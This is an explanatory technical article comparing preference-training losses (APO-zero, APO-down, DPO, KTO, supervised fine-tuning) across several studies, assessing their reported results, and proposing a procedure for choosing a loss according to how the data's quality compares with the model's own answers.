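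APO-down's first step moves the model away from the rejected response and doesn't depend on the chosen one. If the rejected response has quality 6, this step helps a model at 9 and harms a model at 5. So APO-down should work only if the model is better than the rejected response, a condition missing from the rule. Real responses differ in much more than quality, but this condition fits the experimental results surprisingly well.

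### Four datasets from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four preference datasets, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge or editor:

- **Off-policy:** both responses come from UltraFeedback. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen ones.
- **On-policy:** Llama writes two answers and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better one.
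- **CLAIR** (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions): Llama's answer is the rejected response, and GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of it is the chosen one.
- **Stronger Preferred:** Llama's answer is again the rejected response, but GPT-4 Turbo writes the chosen one from scratch.

For CLAIR, GPT-4 Turbo had to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging while copying everything that needed no correction. In one example, the revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants from two to three and keeps the answer's outline. The two responses in a CLAIR pair share 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% in Stronger Preferred. The same strong model produces the chosen responses in both datasets, so comparing the datasets helps separate the benefit of small, targeted differences from that of a stronger model.

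The researchers trained Llama on each dataset with DPO, APO-zero, APO-down, the paired version of KTO, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Each run lasted 18 epochs (passes through the data), with β = 0.1 for the four preference losses. They tested a checkpoint from every epoch on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version, 17 points behind GPT-4 Turbo, and 40.5% on the August version, which has different questions.

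The tables show the changes in score reported in the 2024 preprint. The first number in each cell is the gain at the best checkpoint, and the second is the average over all 18 checkpoints.

| June 2024 questions | APO-zero | APO-down | DPO | KTO, paired | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | +0.80 / −1.99 | +2.70 / +0.64 | +1.10 / −0.74 | −1.00 / −2.89 | −1.95 / −1.63 |
| On-policy | +4.65 / +0.02 | +3.65 / +1.60 | +4.00 / +0.56 | +2.45 / −0.51 | +0.65 / −0.91 |
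| CLAIR | +7.65 / +2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 | +0.55 / −1.68 | +2.15 / +0.79 | +0.65 / −0.91 |
| Stronger Preferred | −1.70 / −2.72 | −6.50 / −12.51 | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.20 / −5.21 | +2.45 / +0.49 |

| August 2024 questions | APO-zero | APO-down | DPO | KTO, paired | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | +4.65 / +1.26 | +4.80 / +3.52 | +4.30 / +2.85 | +4.05 / +1.18 | +2.85 / +0.42 |
| On-policy | +5.35 / +2.19 | +4.25 / +3.06 | +5.20 / +2.71 | +5.05 / +1.13 | +4.20 / +2.55 |
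| CLAIR | +5.95 / +4.39 | −1.20 / −3.61 | +5.05 / +2.77 | +4.65 / +2.92 | +2.70 / +0.92 |
| Stronger Preferred | −4.85 / −12.02 | +1.65 / +0.16 | −3.10 / −4.40 | +2.25 / +0.50 | +5.05 / +2.73 |

The CLAIR data supports the rule best. Its chosen responses improve on the model's own, and APO-zero has the highest score on both sets of questions, whether we take the best checkpoint or the average. APO-zero's 7.65-point gain closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, while APO-down leaves the model worse than it was before training.

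The off-policy results also fit, though less clearly. APO-down's average is 2.6 points higher than APO-zero's in June and 2.3 points higher in August, but its best August checkpoint leads by only 0.15. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, a separate test, DPO gained slightly more than APO-down with this dataset (2.94 points against 2.40).

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues consider the on-policy data suited to APO-zero, since the better of two samples is usually a little better than the model's typical answer. APO-zero has the best single checkpoint on both sets of questions, but APO-down has the better average on both. A downward direction isn't surprising here, because the better of two samples is on average at the 67th percentile of the model's own output, below the 77th-percentile threshold that QRPO's targets imply at β = 0.1.

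By the rule, APO-zero should also suit Stronger Preferred, but all four preference losses do worse there than supervised fine-tuning. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that these losses train the model on any difference between the two responses, and many of the differences have nothing to do with quality when GPT-4 Turbo writes its answer from scratch. Supervised fine-tuning also raises the likelihood of the chosen response, so raising it may be right, and the harm may come from training against the model's own answers.

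The toy calculation may explain why APO-down did so badly on CLAIR. CLAIR's rejected responses are the model's own typical answers, so $\mu - y_l$ is about zero, and moving away from them has no consistent effect on quality. Stronger Preferred has the same kind of rejected response. In the other two datasets, the rejected responses are mostly worse than the model's average, and APO-down improved the model on both.

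### How far to trust the numbers

Some entries in the results must be wrong. For supervised fine-tuning on off-policy data, the average June change (−1.63) is higher than the best (−1.95), which is impossible. Supervised fine-tuning also has identical June results on the on-policy and CLAIR datasets, including the standard deviation, although the August results differ.

A third problem is that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues may have accidentally swapped the August entries for APO-zero and APO-down on Stronger Preferred. In all the other runs, the average gain is 1.5 to 5.7 points higher in August than in June, but on this dataset APO-zero's drops by 9.3 points and APO-down's rises by 12.7. Exchanging the two entries would make both changes small and positive. APO-zero would then beat APO-down on this dataset in both months, as the rule predicts.

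The appendix effectively contains a partial replication, in which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split every pair into two separate examples and trained with an unpaired version of APO-zero. The ordinary APO-zero loss is already a sum of one term per response, so the split changes which responses share an update but leaves the total loss the same. On CLAIR, the best gain still fell from 7.65 to 1.40 points in June and from 5.95 to 3.20 in August. Both figures remain better than APO-down's, which supports the same preferred direction but leaves the size of the gain in doubt. On the on-policy data, the unpaired version averaged +3.92 in August, above APO-down's +3.06, so the order of the two losses there is uncertain.

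Each cell appears to come from one training run, and the paper's standard deviations measure the spread between checkpoints of that run. The June test has 988 questions, so a score near 41% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints on the test itself also biases the reported score upward. A difference of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, including the 1.9 points by which APO-down's best June checkpoint beats APO-zero's on off-policy data.

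More than half of the 7.65-point gain comes from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Revised answers to general prompts probably taught the model few new facts, so some of the gain may come from a change in how it presents its answers.

The researchers also did not directly measure whether the off-policy responses were worse than Llama's. They relied on Chatbot Arena ratings, which rank whole models by human votes. But a weaker model sometimes writes the better answer, and UltraFeedback's chosen responses had already won a comparison. Fewer than 80% of those responses may therefore be worse than what Llama would write.

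### Learning from data weaker than the model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can gain a good deal from pairs of responses worse than its own, although the 8-out-of-10 example might suggest otherwise. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between two responses can guide a model to improve beyond both.

They first tested this on something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9.

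| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

The chosen answers had fewer headings than the model's own, yet after DPO the model wrote almost fourteen times as many as before. A model that writes 81 headings will hardly ever write three, so the chosen answers must have become much less likely. An objective that kept their likelihood high would have worked against this increase. But the model ended up making nearly every word a heading, which nobody wants, so the experiment also shows how far a model can overshoot when the loss has no fixed stopping point.

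The effect on general quality is much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback responses by models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DPO on the remaining pairs raised that model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 54.0. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5 and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 56.1.

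In another test, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to the 3-billion-parameter model's. Its average rose by 0.4 points. The average fell by 0.7 when they reversed the labels, and by 1.2 when they fine-tuned the model on its own answers.

Gains were larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Geng and colleagues paired answers from small models with answers from even smaller ones, and always labeled the larger model's answer as better.

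| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The best of these small-model datasets matched the original Tülu 3 data, whose developers used models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as a judge. But not all of the gain came from weaker data. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on average, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and its MATH score of 63.1 is twice as high. The GSM8K result with Qwen 2.5 1.5B is a clearer example of a gain from weaker data. That model scores only 66.2 on GSM8K, but training Tülu to prefer its answers to those of a 0.5B model raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

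In the slides *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) report 81.5% accuracy after preference training on weak data, compared with 46.4% after fine-tuning on it. The lower accuracy is the harm that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warned about, but it comes from imitating the chosen responses. Training on the difference between those responses and worse ones avoided this harm. These results are consistent with the rule for choosing an APO loss, and they suggest that weak pairs are worth keeping as long as the loss can lower the likelihood of both responses.

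Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier, which sorts points into two classes. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher align with the correct classifier, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on the teachers' labels improves the student with high probability if there are enough dimensions, the training settings are suitable, and

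$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points toward the student's existing errors. Neither teacher has to be better than the student. In high dimensions, $s$ is small for most pairs of teachers, because unrelated errors rarely line up. Language models trained on similar text may share more of their errors than this.

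The factor $1 - \alpha_0^2$ shrinks from 0.75 to 0.19 as $\alpha_0$ grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so a better student gains less from the same pair of teachers. But we can't use the theorem to decide which way to anchor, because with only two possible labels, the margin fixes both probabilities and leaves no level to choose.

### Data much stronger than the model

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the quality of 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. Performance after DPO rose with the gap between the chosen and rejected ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off.

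The absolute quality of the chosen responses mattered less. Once they were about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own, improving them further helped DPO little. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning helped only when the chosen responses came from a stronger model, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model.

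Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. They paired the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B and 14B models, so even the rejected responses were far better than the student's own. The likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are strong, because DPO then lowers the probability of good behavior. Upward anchoring seems most appropriate for such data, but the experiments used DPO, with SimPO in one ablation, so they don't show whether APO-zero would have kept the model from getting worse.

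The Allen Institute for AI, where several of the researchers work, later used delta learning to train its Olmo 3 models. A developer using this method chooses pairs for the gap in quality between the two responses and pays less attention to whether the likelihood of the chosen response rises or falls.

### APO-zero in SmolLM3 and other recent models

Hugging Face chose an anchored loss for SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters that it introduced in July 2025 (*SmolLM3*, 2025). According to *smol training HF* (2025), a Chinese-language summary of its training, the developers used Qwen3-32B to write good answers and Qwen3-0.6B to write poor ones, producing more than 250,000 pairs. The summary attributes the choice of APO over DPO to APO's finer control over how far training moves the model.

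A model with ten times as many parameters as SmolLM3 should write better answers than SmolLM3 does, so under the rule APO-zero is the loss to use. The wide gap between the two Qwen models also fits the findings on delta learning. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that APO-zero improved on the supervised fine-tuned model by 15 to 20 percentage points on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. Both accounts are second-hand, and a gain over the starting model doesn't show how much DPO would have added with the same pairs.

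On some tasks, the source of the data matters more than the direction of the loss. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that further training SmolLM3 with GRPO nearly doubled its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with offline methods such as APO. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model generates new solutions and is rewarded for correct ones.

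There is no sign yet that an upward anchor helps very small models. Yao and colleagues expected APO-zero to suit weak models because it adjusts each response's likelihood separately, but its AlpacaEval scores in their test were too close to DPO's to tell the two methods apart. DPO won 34.4% of comparisons, or 15.0% after correcting for answer length, and APO-zero was within one percentage point of both figures.

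The speech experiments by Vu and colleagues are a more varied test, with two models and two sources of chosen speech. The table gives the word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, on two test sets (LibriTTS and SEED). Lower is better, and β is 0.1 throughout.

| Model and chosen speech | Before training | DPO | APO-zero | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, human recordings | 3.87 / 4.27 | 4.59 / 6.33 | 3.73 / 3.70 | 3.76 / 3.74 |
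| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 / 4.27 | 3.27 / 2.60 | 3.32 / 2.65 | 3.62 / 3.24 |
| GPT-SoVITS, human recordings | 9.50 / 4.27 | 18.12 / 5.25 | 11.78 / 3.83 | 9.71 / 3.97 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 / 4.27 | 7.54 / 4.46 | 6.73 / 4.00 | 7.20 / 4.52 |

With human recordings, DPO made both models harder to understand, and APO-zero avoided most or all of the damage. With speech from Qwen3-TTS, a stronger synthesizer, DPO and APO-zero improved CosyVoice about equally, although the chosen likelihood fell under DPO and rose under APO-zero. A rising chosen likelihood didn't guarantee clearer speech. When GPT-SoVITS learned from human recordings with APO-zero, the chosen likelihood rose, but the error rate on LibriTTS also rose, from 9.50% to 11.78%.

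APO-zero was also much less sensitive to β than DPO. When Vu and colleagues reduced β to 0.01, the error rate under DPO rose to 29.78% for CosyVoice and 63.02% for human recordings, while under APO-zero it stayed at 3.77% for both. This robustness may be a better reason to use APO-zero than its average performance.

Human recordings are a doubtful example of data stronger than the model. They have a lower word error rate than CosyVoice's speech (3.40% against 3.87%), but they score lower on an automatic measure of sound quality (4.15 against 4.48). They also lose most of their advantage in intelligibility when converted into the tokens that CosyVoice trains on. A developer can only decide which side is stronger on a particular measure, and should apply that measure to the data in the form the model will receive.

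Neither Yao and colleagues nor Vu and colleagues tested APO-down. The evidence for a loss designed to lower the likelihood of the chosen response therefore still comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest comparing all three kinds of text before training: the model's own answers, the chosen responses and the rejected ones.

1. Draw a few hundred prompts from the preference dataset and have the model write several answers to each.
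2. Give the answers and both labeled responses to one judge, without saying where they came from, and ask for a score on the same scale.
3. For each prompt, subtract the average score of the model's answers from the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.
4. Choose a loss from the average differences, then run a short training trial with that loss and with DPO, and compare newly generated answers.

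The same judge should score both the model's answers and the data, because an 8 from one judge may be a 6 from another. If that judge gives long answers higher scores, the bias will at least apply to both. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the share of correct answers is a better measure than any judge's score.

A few hundred prompts are enough to decide for the whole dataset. If the difference between the chosen response and the model's answers has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, the average over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.1 points. The table lists reasonable starting points and the closest evidence for each case.

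| Chosen responses, compared with the model | Rejected responses, compared with the model | Starting point | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Worse | APO-zero | SmolLM3 |
| Better, and close to its own wording | About equal | APO-zero | CLAIR |
| Better, but written independently | About equal | Supervised fine-tuning, with APO-zero as the alternative | Stronger Preferred, speech models |
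| Better | Also better | Supervised fine-tuning, with APO-zero untested | Qwen 72B over 32B |
| Slightly better | Slightly worse | Little to choose between them | On-policy data |
| Worse | Worse still | APO-down or DPO | UltraFeedback, delta learning |

Researchers have tested several of these choices separately, but no published experiment has followed the whole procedure to check whether the scores predict the best loss. Nobody has established how much better than the model's the chosen responses must be before APO-zero beats APO-down, or whether this threshold depends on β.

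A single direction may not suit a mixed dataset. If half the chosen responses are better than the model's answers and half are worse, the average difference is close to zero and doesn't reveal either group. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose scoring each pair with an existing reward model and choosing its APO variant accordingly, but they leave this for future work. QRPO is the closest tested method, since it sets the direction for each response according to that response's rank among the model's own samples.

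Decisions about single pairs are noisier. If the model's answers to a prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of four answers has a standard error of 0.5, before counting the judge's errors. A sensible but also untested approach would be to use the two APO losses only where the difference is large, and to use DPO for the close cases or drop them.

### When the model overtakes its data

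The right direction can change during training. If a chosen response scores 8 and the model's own answers score 7, training should make the chosen response more likely. Once the model's answers score 9, doing so moves the model toward a worse answer. Developers who train for many epochs on a fixed dataset should therefore sample from the model again between rounds and compare its new answers with the chosen responses.

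Switching losses halfway through training also requires a new reference model. Once APO-zero has raised a chosen response's reward to +2, APO-down pushes that reward down less than half as strongly as it would from zero. Using a frozen copy of the current model as the reference resets all rewards to zero.

On-policy pairs largely avoid this problem, because the better of two new samples is always slightly better than the current model's average. Hugging Face's playbook cites an experiment at FAIR, Meta's research lab, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 53.7% of the problems on a math test after ordinary DPO and 58.7% after online DPO, which keeps drawing new samples from the model during training. GRPO gave about the same result as online DPO.

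New samples from a model can make it worse if they serve only as rejected responses. Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice for one epoch on speech that began with Qwen3-TTS's version and continued with CosyVoice's own. They then generated new rejected speech from the improved model and trained for another epoch, with Qwen3-TTS's full versions as the chosen responses. The second epoch raised the word error rate by 1.04 points under DPO (95% interval 0.68 to 1.50) but did not clearly change it under APO-zero. Vu and colleagues suggest that rejecting the improved model's speech may have trained it away from what it had just learned, but they can't be sure because the chosen speech and the optimizer state also changed.
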